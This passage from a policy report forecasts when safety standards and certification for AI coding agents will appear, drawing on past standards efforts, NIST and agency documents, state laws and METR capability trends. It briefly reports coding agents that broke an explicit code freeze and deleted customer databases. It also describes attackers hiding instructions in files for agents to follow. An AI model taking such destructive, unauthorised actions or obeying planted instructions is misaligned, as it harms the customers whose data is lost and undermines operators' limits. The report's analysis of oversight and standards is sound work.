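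NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) sets out three lines of work: supporting industry-led standards, encouraging open protocols that let agents work together, and researching agent security and identity. Under the first, NIST plans to study gaps in existing standards and write voluntary guidelines for others to use in drafting standards. The initiative could therefore meet its goals without NIST publishing its own agent standard.

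NIST began by seeking outside input. Its request for information on agent security closed on 9 March 2026, and comments on its concept paper about agent identity and authorisation closed on 2 April. It also planned listening sessions, starting in April, on what was keeping particular industries from adopting AI.

Agent identity has since become a separate subject. When an agent changes a file, the company needs to know which agent did it, on whose behalf, and with what permission. NIST staff began a series of blog posts on this in August, and the second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October. Blog posts are not requirements, but agreement on identity may come early because companies already have standards for identifying people and programs. The Orange Book's C2 class also began with logging in and recording what each user did.

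### Incident practices and a vocabulary of attacks

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), dated 16 October, is the most developed federal document so far. It comes from CAISSI, the National Security Agency's Super Intelligence Security Center, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It contains ten voluntary practices, arranged in five stages from preparing for an incident to reporting it. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but note that they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

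The agencies' definitions may last longer than their advice. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's stated or unstated limits. Lemkin's case would probably qualify, because the agent broke an explicit freeze. The Amazon case is harder to classify, since engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes and the two sides disagree about the permissions. The agencies also define near-misses, which aviation has long found useful to record, but they left a severity scale to future work.

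The definition leaves out attacks. If an attacker hides instructions in a file and the agent follows them, the agencies treat the action as instructed. NIST covers such attacks in a separate document, so the old division between safety and security has already reappeared in work on agents.

The draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Hamin wrote it with four co-authors from NIST, Northeastern University, the UK AI Security Institute and the company ElevenLabs. NIST released it on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December. It continues an earlier NIST series on the subject. According to NIST (2026), the new edition concentrates on agents and indexes attacks on them separately.

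NIST intends this taxonomy to give later standards a common language. That should save time, because a committee that must first argue over what counts as an attack will take longer to agree on defences. But the taxonomy contains no requirements to comply with. It supplies ideas for criteria, as the Anderson panel's report did in 1972, and the Defense Department published its criteria 11 years later.

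### Other bodies and private certificates

The best-known AI standards from other bodies cover more than coding agents. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. Independent auditors can certify that a company meets it, but they certify the management system rather than any particular agent, so a certified company could still release an agent that deletes customers' data.

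ETSI's EN 304 223 is more technical and sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It developed quickly. The British government published a voluntary code in January 2025, ETSI turned it into a technical specification that April, and the European standard followed about a year after the code. The drafters started from a nearly finished text, as the first DO-178 committee did. Many of the requirements are relevant to coding agents, but the standard applies to AI systems in general.

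Engineers have submitted drafts to the IETF on how agents should identify themselves and get permission to use services. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless renewed, so the number of drafts shows interest rather than progress. A draft becomes more significant when a working group adopts it. These proposals mainly cover communication between systems, which matters for coding agents, but they don't address whether the code agents write is safe.

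Industry groups have moved faster on conventions. AGENTS.md is a format for a file of instructions that coding agents read when they start on a project, and it is specific to coding agents. OpenAI contributed it in December 2025 to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, to which Anthropic gave its protocol for connecting models to outside tools. These conventions help products work together, but they contain no safety requirements that a product could be certified against. Also in December 2025, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer security group, published a list of the ten main risks in agent applications. Companies can use the list as a checklist, but it doesn't define what counts as passing.

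AIUC-1 comes closest to a certificate for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, wrote it for AI agents of all kinds. It covers security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability, and harm to society. Independent auditors assess each company that applies, and technical tests continue through the year. The start-up revises the standard every quarter and links certification to insurance.

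Insurance gives the start-up a reason to be strict, because lax certificates could cost it or its partners money. But it also has a reason to be lenient, as do the laboratories that vendors pay. We won't have evidence of which motive is stronger until there are enough insurance claims to compare certified agents with uncertified ones.

AIUC-1 also isn't a consensus standard as this field uses the term, since one company controls the text. It could still matter a great deal, because rules can take effect without being official. TÜV was certifying safety controllers against an unfinished German standard in 1995, and the card companies' private rules became binding on shops within months. If large customers began to insist on AIUC-1, it could become binding in practice before any official standard exists.

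| Document | Status on 5 December 2026 | Specific to coding agents? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST concept paper on agent identity | Comments closed in April | No, agents in general |
| NIST posts on agent identity | Two published, in August and October | No, agents in general |
| Federal incident practices | Version 1.0, voluntary | No, mainly training and testing of agents |
| NIST attack taxonomy | Draft, comments due 18 December | No, AI systems, with a focus on agents |
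| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published, certifiable | No, management of AI |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published, voluntary | No, AI systems in general |
| AGENTS.md | In use | Yes, but a file format |
| AIUC-1 | In use, revised quarterly | No, agents in general |

Standards bodies sometimes register projects months before they attract any publicity, so this table may be missing some. Before relying on it, readers can check for new entries in the work programmes of ISO/IEC's AI committee and ETSI, and in the IETF's list of working groups.

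### Coding agents on the five milestones

The definitions used for the Orange Book give the following result.

| Milestone | Coding agents in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Spread of agents in 2025; no single event |
| Start of formal work | None known for a dedicated safety standard; NIST's initiative is preparatory |
| First publication | None known |
| First binding demand | None known |
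| Routine certification | None known for coding agents as such |

The case against counting the October incident practices as a first publication is stronger than the case for it. The agencies didn't use a consensus process, they addressed the practices mainly to organisations that train and test agents, and nobody certifies compliance. The practices resemble the HSE's 1981 booklet on microprocessors, an official document that preceded the first parts of IEC 61508 by 17 years. Counting them would put first publication only eight months after NIST's announcement.

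Whether AIUC-1 counts depends on the same choice. It counts in a forecast of when customers will first be able to buy a certified agent, but not in a forecast of when governments will have a text they can cite. Any published forecast should state which of the two dates it predicts.

### How existing safety standards treat an agent

An engineer who uses a coding agent on software for an aircraft, a car or a refinery's shutdown system is already working under a safety standard. These standards treat the agent as a software tool, like a compiler, and require engineers to assess what would happen if it made a mistake.

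Aviation's rules are the most explicit. A tool needs qualification only if the company uses it to eliminate, reduce or automate a required process without checking the tool's output in the usual way. The tool qualification level, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5, depends on how the company uses the tool and how critical the aircraft software is. DO-330 sets out the evidence the company needs at each level.

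An aircraft's landing-gear warning sounds when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up. Suppose the warning's software is level A. A company could use a coding agent on that software in several ways.

| Use of the agent | Level A software | Level C software |
|---|---|---|
| Writes code that engineers review and test in full | No qualification | No qualification |
| Replaces a human review of the code | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
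| Replaces a review, and the company drops other checks because of it | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Writes code that goes into the aircraft without the usual checks | TQL-1 | TQL-3 |

In the first case the agent may write the whole program. The engineers trace each line to a requirement, run the three tests that level A requires for this warning, and measure their coverage with a conventional tool. If the agent has confused "low" with "high", a test should expose the mistake. The standard applies equally to code written by people and by agents, so companies can already use agents this way, although checking may take up most of the time the agent saved.

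Suppose the company next wants the agent to review code that people have written. At TQL-5 it doesn't have to show how the agent was developed. It must write down what the agent is supposed to do in this role, and show that it does so in the setting where engineers will use it. The company might plant 300 known errors in sample programs. If the agent found all of them, and the samples were representative, the company could be about 95% confident that the agent misses fewer than 1% of similar errors, because

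0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

DO-330 doesn't prescribe this calculation, and a certification authority might not accept it. Real errors may differ from planted ones. An agent may also give different outputs for the same input, and DO-178B allowed only deterministic tools to qualify. The company would have to reassess its evidence and perhaps repeat the tests for each new version of the underlying model.

Level A adds another difficulty because many of its checks must be independent of the developer. If one agent writes the code and a second copy of the same model reviews it, both may misread a requirement in the same way, so a cautious authority would be right to question whether the review was independent.

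Coding agents cannot currently meet TQL-1, the level in the last row of the table. It requires evidence about the tool's own development comparable to what level A requires for aircraft software, including links from the tool's requirements to its code. A neural network has no such links, a problem that aviation's machine-learning committee also faces.

A company can avoid much of the problem by qualifying something simpler than the agent. For example, if the agent writes a mathematical proof along with its code, the company could qualify the small program that checks the proof and treat the code as unverified until the proof passes.

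Other industries use the same idea with different scales. IEC 61508's strictest class, T3, covers tools such as compilers whose output can end up in the running program, so a coding agent that writes code belongs there. Under ISO 26262, engineers judge whether a tool's error could affect safety and how likely they are to catch it. If they are very likely to catch it, the tool needs no qualification.

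These rules protect the people who depend on the finished product, not the company that uses the tool. A qualified agent could write faultless code for an aircraft and then delete the project's backups, and nothing in tool qualification is designed to prevent that. The rules don't cover the deletions at Replit's customer and at PocketOS because the harm came from the agent's actions on other systems, not from errors in the code it delivered.

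### State laws that could cite a standard

Three American states have passed laws regulating the largest AI developers, and any of these laws could eventually give legal force to a standard. They mainly address catastrophic harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. They cover coding agents only because many run on such models. A smaller company that builds an agent on another firm's model would generally fall outside these laws.

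California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The law doesn't require any particular standard, so a developer could explain that it had considered one and rejected it. But developers must comply with the frameworks they publish, so a standard that a developer writes into its framework becomes enforceable against it.

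In this way, California could produce a first binding requirement without new legislation, though only for developers that chose to adopt the standard. The date would be hard to spot because the requirement would appear as a revision to a company's own document, not as an official announcement.

The incident-reporting rules in SB 53 would not have covered any of the incidents described above. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the law defines these mainly by deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, and a deleted customer database falls far below both thresholds. State reports will therefore be a poor source of data on ordinary coding-agent failures, and anyone drafting a standard will depend on voluntary disclosures for some time.

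New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the state had opened registration for large developers. Here too, the law covers developers with revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. A developer that operates in both states has good reason to write one framework that satisfies both laws, so a standard adopted for one would probably apply to the other.

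Illinois went further with SB 315, which was signed in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, so auditors have a little over a year to prepare.

Illinois is the most likely of the three states to create steady demand for a standard, because auditors need criteria. An accepted standard for agents would let different auditors ask developers the same questions. Without one, they may have to judge each developer largely against the framework it wrote, much as a Common Criteria laboratory judges a product against the security target its vendor wrote.

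## Making the forecast

Auditors in Illinois will need criteria for judging AI developers in 2028, and there are roughly even odds that a consensus specification for coding agents will exist by the middle of that year. A full international standard will probably take until about 2031. Both estimates start from how long similar efforts took and then adjust for how coding agents differ.

### Reference-class forecasting

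The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky outlined this method, now called reference-class forecasting, in 1979. They argued that planners concentrate on the details of their own project and pay too little attention to how similar projects went, so they usually underestimate how long it will take. The remedy is an "outside view", which *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes as based on the actual performance of comparable projects.

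Kahneman's own example was a committee he had joined in Israel to write a school curriculum on judgement and decision-making. Its members expected to need about two more years. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's committee took eight years to finish.

Standards committees have the same difficulty. In May 2011, seven months before DO-178C came out, Elliott, who had helped write it, still gave its dates as "2005 – 2011 (maybe)".

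Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 papers on the method in *Reference class forecasting* and found generally favourable but mixed results. Bayram and Al-Jibouri, for example, found that it improved cost forecasts for public buildings in Turkey, using records of 420 projects. Fridgeirsson saw no urgent need for Iceland's road authority to adopt it, because the authority's existing forecasts worked well enough. Batselier and Vanhoucke found that it beat two common techniques, but only when the past projects closely resembled the new one.

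Most of these papers concern the cost of buildings, roads and power stations, so they provide only indirect evidence about committees. Construction planners also use the method to correct an official estimate, for instance by adding the average overrun. NIST promised guidelines "in the months ahead" but gave no date for a standard, so a forecaster has no official estimate to correct and must use the historical durations directly.

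### The historical intervals

The last column of the table adds each drafting time to 17 February 2026, the day NIST launched its agent initiative.

| Effort | Drafting time | Adoption lag | Date if coding agents take as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178 | 20 months | About 8 months | October 2027 |
| First Cyber Resilience Act standard | 21 months | None yet | November 2027 |
| DO-178A | About 2 years | 17 months | Early 2028 |
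| DO-178B | 3.2 to 3.4 years | 6 weeks | Mid-2029 |
| First AI Act standard | 41 months | Over 13 months, after a postponement | July 2029 |
| Orange Book | 46 months | 28 months | December 2029 |
| IEC 62304 | About 5 years | 2.5 years | Early 2031 |
| ISO 26262 | 6 years | No exact date | Early 2032 |
| Common Criteria | 6 to 9 years | About 3 years | 2032 to 2035 |
| DO-178C | About 82 months | 19 months | Late 2032 |
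| Aviation's machine-learning standard | At least 6.9 years, unfinished | None yet | 2033 or later |
| IEC 61508 | About 13 years to the first parts | No exact date | About 2039 |

DO-178A, B and C revised an existing standard. The other nine efforts either produced a first edition or have yet to produce one, so they are the better reference class for coding-agent standards. Their median duration is five years, which is how long IEC 62304 took, and five years from NIST's launch is February 2031. The unfinished aviation standard has already taken longer than five years, so its completion date can't change the median.

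Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes Kahneman's advice to look at more than one reference class and think further if they disagree. ISO reported an average of 3.6 years for standards it published in 2002. That figure may be too low, because ISO had cancelled some late projects and restarted them at a later stage. The European Commission's average is six years. Five years falls between the two. IETF standards took just over two years in the 1990s and early 2000s, but many were narrow technical documents about how products communicate.

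### Adjusting for coding agents

The table treats NIST's launch as the first meeting of a drafting committee, but no such committee is known to have met. Drafting of the Orange Book began roughly one and a half to two and a half years after the Defense Department's 1977 initiative. The same gap would put the start of drafting for coding agents between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The calculation below uses October 2027, towards the early end of that range, because companies already want a standard to certify against.

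Existing texts should save time. Six of the nine efforts began with a closely related document, and their median was 4.2 years, about 10 months shorter than the median for all nine. A committee on coding agents could borrow from ETSI's security requirements for AI systems, NIST's classification of attacks and the rules for qualifying software tools. None of these is close to a finished standard for agents, so subtracting 10 months is fairly generous.

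AI could also draft text, compare proposals and sort comments. If AI had halved the 44 months that IEC 61508's third edition spent on work other than voting, the edition would have gone from committee draft to final vote in 27 months instead of 49. But AI makes comments easier to write as well as to answer, and it can't settle a dispute between companies that would each gain from a different rule. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, explained in 2005 that long ballots give national bodies time to consult their members and translate the draft. National bodies still need time for consultation, although translation is now quick.

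A standard for coding agents would need tests as well as text, and models have been weaker at designing tests. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked models to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's employees considered none of the evaluations useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar". Six months seems a reasonable allowance for AI assistance, but it is a guess.

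Political pressure has grown too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that a possible slowdown in AI development became front-page news in the United States that summer. But the AI Act's committees missed their deadlines despite pressure, and wider interest brings more people who want a say. Pressure is more likely to produce a short specification quickly than to speed up a full international standard, so the estimate for the full standard does not adjust for it.

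The calculation for the international standard is therefore

5.0 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 3.7 years,

and 3.7 years from October 2027 is mid-2031. This is close to the unadjusted date of February 2031, but only because the late start roughly cancels the savings.

A specification can take a faster route. DO-178, the first Cyber Resilience Act standard and the IETF's unendorsed documents all took 20 or 21 months, and 20 months from December 2026 is August 2028. A specification could come sooner, because ETSI took about three months to turn the British government's code on AI security into a technical specification, and a standards body may already have an unannounced project. Mid-2028 is therefore a reasonable central estimate.

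### Four dated estimates

The dates and probabilities in this table are this report's own estimates. The last column gives the chance that each event happens by the end of 2040, and the dates assume that it does. Under that assumption, the event is as likely to happen before the central date as after it, and there should be an 80% chance that it happens within the range.

| Event | Central date | Range | Chance by end of 2040 |
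|---|---|---|---|
| Published consensus specification | Mid-2028 | Mid-2027 to 2031 | 95% |
| Full international standard | Mid-2031 | 2029 to 2038 | 75% |
| First binding demand | Mid-2030 | 2028 to 2035 | 85% |
| Routine certification | 2033 | 2029 to 2039 | 70% |

A consensus specification here means a document that a committee has approved by consensus and that sets safety or security requirements for coding agents. A document for AI agents in general counts if it contains requirements specifically for agents that write and run code. AGENTS.md doesn't count because it is a file format, and AIUC-1 doesn't count because it is one company's text. The international standard must come from ISO, the IEC or both, and be a full standard rather than a technical specification.

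The binding demand can refer to either document, so it doesn't have to wait for the international standard. A private contract counts only if it applies across the industry. The median adoption lag for the four editions of DO-178, the Orange Book, IEC 62304, the Common Criteria and the payment card standard was 18 months. Aviation had a regulator that approved every product, which coding agents lack, and without the aviation cases the median is 29 months. Adding 18 to 29 months to mid-2028 gives a date between the end of 2029 and late 2030.

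Routine certification means independent bodies certify at least five coding agents a year, from several makers, against either document. The Orange Book scheme took almost nine years from publication to reach five evaluations a year. FIPS 140-3 had 19 validated modules about three and a half years after NIST began accepting submissions, but that programme already had laboratories and reviewers from the previous version. Counted from mid-2028, these precedents give dates between the end of 2031 and 2037. The central date is closer to the earlier date because auditors are already assessing agents under AIUC-1, and some auditors could switch to a consensus document.

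The estimated chances of success are more subjective than the dates, because few records of failed committees survive. The estimate for the international standard is only 75%, partly because ISO and the IEC may decide that general AI standards are enough, or that the technology changes too quickly for a document that takes years to revise.

### How far agents could advance in the meantime

METR measures progress with a "time horizon", the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

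DO-178's drafting time of 20 months would leave room for

20 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 5.6 doublings, or a 47-fold increase.

A horizon of 27 hours would become about 1,270 hours, or 32 weeks of full-time work. Over the Orange Book's 46 months, the horizon would grow about 7,000-fold, to more than 90 years of full-time work, and it is hard to say what a single task of that length would be.

The doubling time has shortened. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, 20 months would bring only a sevenfold increase. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argued in February 2026 that growth of about tenfold a year would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure, a doubling every 3.6 months, is still tenfold a year, so it shows no slowdown yet.

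Forecasters have had trouble with this trend even over a few months. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. But the statistical range for that model was 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's later figure of 27 hours is close to the original prediction. The tasks had changed by then, so the comparison is only approximate.

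Measurement error affects the horizons more than their rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of handling uncertain human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while one plausible kind of error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Even a 10% error in the doubling time would compound, turning the 47-fold increase into anything from 33-fold to 72-fold.

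Multiplying task length by the same factor may not add the same amount of difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute that the horizons had grown exponentially.

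The gap between tests and ordinary work is a more serious problem for anyone drafting a standard. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks have clear instructions and answers a computer can check, whereas most jobs depend on background knowledge and other people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at an 80% success rate with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. The best models' horizon, estimated from test scores, was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's own figure and 177 times Google's, which implies workplace horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

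Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, and some of the workplace tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But a gap this large makes it risky to base requirements on test scores, while a limit on what an agent may delete is useful whichever figure is right.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects change to come much sooner than new rules would, judging by the record of past standards. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than trade the AI for a team of the world's best researchers. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that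 AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The group's biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their more detailed model gave a median of February 2027.

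These forecasts deserve attention but also some caution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central estimate. METR's views have also changed quickly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

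In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also wrote that they had become less willing to rely on METR's horizons alone, because nobody knows what horizon would let a company replace its programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

If the November forecast is right, AI will overtake the best human researchers before any of the four central dates for standards. Committees could then use that AI to draft and test requirements, and the six-month allowance would be much too small. Committees would still have to vote, and ISO's ballots alone take almost five months. A small group could publish a specification much sooner if its members agreed on what they wanted.

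### Three objections

**Nine efforts are a very small sample.** Flyvbjerg and colleagues, by comparison, checked their forecasts for Hong Kong roads against 863 similar projects. Nine can still give a valid range. If the next effort is like the other nine, it has a one in ten chance of being the fastest of the ten and the same chance of being the slowest. That leaves an 80% chance that it takes between 20 months and 13 years, which would mean finishing between October 2027 and early 2039, counting from NIST's launch.

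The median is steadier than that range suggests. If any one of the nine efforts is left out, it stays between 4.4 and 5.5 years. But most of these efforts are well known because they succeeded, so the forecast gives the chance of failure separately. Adding more cases would not necessarily help, since according to Cantarelli and colleagues, a broader class provides more data but also more variation.

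**Software companies can move sooner.** This is largely true. AGENTS.md and AIUC-1 already exist, and the card companies made their security standard binding in six and a half months. A private standard could become binding in 2027 if a few large customers required AIUC-1 in their contracts. The first binding demand in the table would come later because it requires a consensus document.

A successful private standard could speed up or delay the official one. A committee could adopt its text, as ETSI did with the British code, and save a year or more. Or companies might decide that the private standard was good enough and stop sending experts to the committee. Governments would still have reason to want a text that no single company could change every quarter.

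**Coding agents may be unlike any earlier case.** A sentence in a file can change their behaviour, which isn't true of aircraft software, and their makers replace them every two months, which makers of industrial controls don't do. But planners often dismiss past experience because they think their own project is different, a tendency Flyvbjerg calls uniqueness bias. The differences can also slow drafting. Aviation's machine-learning committee faces some of the same technical problems and has been working for almost seven years.

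Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer proposed giving more weight to the most similar cases. Counting the AI Act, Cyber Resilience Act and aviation machine-learning standards twice lowers the median from 5 years to 4.4, which would move the forecast date for the international standard about seven months earlier. The objection is strongest if AI begins to improve itself as quickly as the AI Futures Project expects, because no committee in the table worked under those conditions.

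### Events that should move the dates

The changes below are rough rules for updating the four estimates.

| Event | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| A standards body starts a full international standard for coding agents before October 2027 | Bring the international standard forward by the months gained |
| No such project exists by the end of 2028 | Move the international standard to late 2032 or later, and lower its chance to about 60% |
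| NIST publishes draft requirements, not just advice or vocabulary | Bring the specification forward by about six months |
| The European Commission requests standards for general-purpose AI models | Expect the first one 21 to 41 months after the request |
| A government or a large group of buyers sets a compliance date | Use that date for the binding demand, but allow for a postponement of a year or more |
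| A coding agent causes deaths or very large losses | Bring the binding demand forward by about a year, and leave the international standard where it is |
| National bodies reject a draft | Add at least two years to the international standard |
| Governments or developers slow AI development | Keep the central dates, but trust the historical record more |

EUROCAE plans to publish aviation's machine-learning standard on 31 December 2026. If it does, other committees will have an agreed method to borrow from, at least for models that don't change after training. Another delay would slightly strengthen the case for forecasting long drafting times.

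Forecasters should also update their estimates when a committee goes years without publishing. Four of the nine efforts were still unfinished after five years: ISO 26262, the Common Criteria, aviation's machine-learning standard and IEC 61508. ISO 26262 came out within the next two years, and the Common Criteria may have done so, depending on when its drafting began. If a committee on coding agents has worked for five years without publishing, its chance of finishing in the next two is therefore only about 25% to 50%.

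## Checking how a coding-agent standard could fail

Even if a committee published a standard for coding agents on schedule and governments required it, certified agents might still delete databases as often as uncertified ones. A new certification scheme could repeat several failures of older ones. There is also little evidence on whether certification has made software safer or more secure.

### Whether anyone has measured the benefit

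Nobody had measured the effectiveness of the American Common Criteria programme when GAO audited it in 2006, partly because of secrecy. Laboratories knew which flaws they had found and which the vendors had fixed, but they had signed nondisclosure agreements with the vendors, and the programme had never collected the data. GAO suggested publishing summary totals, which could protect the vendors' secrets.

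In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) compared public records of 5,356 Common Criteria certificates with the US government's database of known vulnerabilities. They could match only 684 certificates to the database's list of products, and they found 362 certified products with at least one known vulnerability. After excluding smartcards, whose makers rarely report flaws to the database, they checked whether stricter evaluation went with better results.

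Products with higher assurance levels had less severe vulnerabilities (a correlation of −0.28) but hardly fewer of them (−0.02). A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 means that one quantity always falls as the other rises. The evaluations may not be the reason for the lower severity, because a company that pays for a strict evaluation may have been careful already, and products at high levels tend to be simpler. The study also had no matching group of uncertified products, although the most common types of flaw were similar to those in open-source software.

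### Flaws that evaluators found

The evidence that evaluators find real problems is stronger. Officials told GAO that evaluations uncovered software flaws in nearly every product and led to an average of two or three fixes per product. The programme had evaluated 127 products by February 2006, which implies roughly 250 to 380 fixes. At 2004 prices for EAL4, each fix would have cost between $100,000 and $375,000 in laboratory fees.

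That is expensive, but evaluation had benefits beyond the fixes. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said evaluations had improved how they developed software, and laboratories reported that vendors often kept using the test methods they had adopted to pass. Of 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products, 15 reported benefits, and 11 said the products' availability had helped them decide what to buy. These are opinions from people inside the system, and nobody knows how many of the flaws the vendors would have found anyway, but they are still good reasons not to dismiss certification as useless.

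### Testing a standard before publishing it

A committee can find weaknesses in its draft standard without waiting years for accident data. *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards* (Graydon and Kelly, 2013) proposes treating a standard as an argument. The reviewer first writes down what users want a certificate to prove, links each requirement to that conclusion, and then looks for missing evidence, hidden assumptions and vague terms. Finally, the reviewer checks each apparent problem against the standard's text, in case the mistake is in the reviewer's reconstruction of the argument.

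Graydon tried this on the Common Criteria. He found 173 apparent problems and discarded 52 at the last step. Of the 121 that remained, 60 concerned missing or inadequate evidence, 28 poor explanations, and most of the other 33 vague wording. For example, the criteria required evaluators to make their search for vulnerabilities "focused" at one level and "methodical" at a higher one, but defined neither word. They also didn't require anyone to measure test coverage, which DO-178 requires from level C upwards.

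One researcher, who was not a security specialist, did this review in several weeks. The method relies on the reviewer's judgement, and Graydon and Kelly deliberately left out the handbook that evaluators use, which might clarify some of the vague points. But a review like this takes far less time than the years spent drafting a standard.

Suppose a draft standard for coding agents is meant to support the claim that a certified agent won't delete live data without permission. It requires a written permissions policy and tests on a practice database. A reviewer using this method would soon notice that the draft doesn't require the permissions in the tests to match the ones customers grant.

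### Aviation's record and the Boeing 737 MAX

In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) wrote that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. He concluded that the approach behind DO-178B seemed to work, but he also credited thorough accident investigations, slow changes in aircraft design, and a few experienced companies that took safety seriously. Any of these might have kept passengers safe under a worse standard. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway agree that aviation software has a good safety record, but say that little is known about whether such standards work, or even what "work" would mean.

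The record also can't confirm the rates that aviation aims for. Rushby describes a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. If a particular catastrophic failure never occurred in that time, we could be 95% confident only that its rate was below

3 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0000003 per hour,

or about once in 3.3 million hours. The target is once in a billion hours, which is 300 times stricter. Today's fleets are larger, but each new type of aircraft brings new software.

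Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners then crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's 2020 textbook on security engineering, explains that Boeing had fitted larger engines further forward on the wing, which made the aircraft harder to control in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the wing met the air, although birds and ground crews often damage these sensors. After a false reading, pilots might have to pull on the controls with about 50 kilograms of force to keep the aircraft level.

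Boeing's safety analysis did not cover what would happen if MCAS switched on by mistake, and the pilots' manual did not describe the software. The eventual fix made MCAS read both of the aircraft's sensors and limited it to acting once per flight.

Whether this counts as a failure of DO-178 depends on how much we expect of it. DO-178 covers whether software meets its requirements, while other guidance covers the safety analysis that produces those requirements. A program that correctly implemented a bad requirement to trust one sensor could satisfy DO-178. Rushby notes that most software errors begin with incorrect requirements.

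Passengers, however, depend on the whole certification process, and that process failed. The FAA had let Boeing's own engineers do much of the evaluation. One argument for this arrangement, which Rushby had described, is that company engineers know their systems better than outsiders do and outnumber them. The 737 MAX is strong evidence that the arrangement needs an independent check, particularly on the requirements.

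### A certificate for part of a product

Microsoft's Windows NT received a certificate for use on workstations without disks, according to Anderson and Fuloria. Few customers used it that way. An accurate certificate can therefore be irrelevant to the systems most buyers own.

The IBM 4758, a device that stored banks' encryption keys, had the same problem in a less obvious form. It was the first product to reach the highest level of FIPS 140, and it had a tamper-detecting mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors to protect it from anyone who tried to open it. But the certificate did not cover the banking software that ran on the device, and *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes an attack on that software.

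The software let users create short keys, which a computer could find by trying every possibility. In 2001 this took two days. Users could also join two short keys into one long key. The device accepted long keys as protection for its most important secrets, so an attacker who had found two short keys could join them and have the device export those secrets encrypted with the resulting key.

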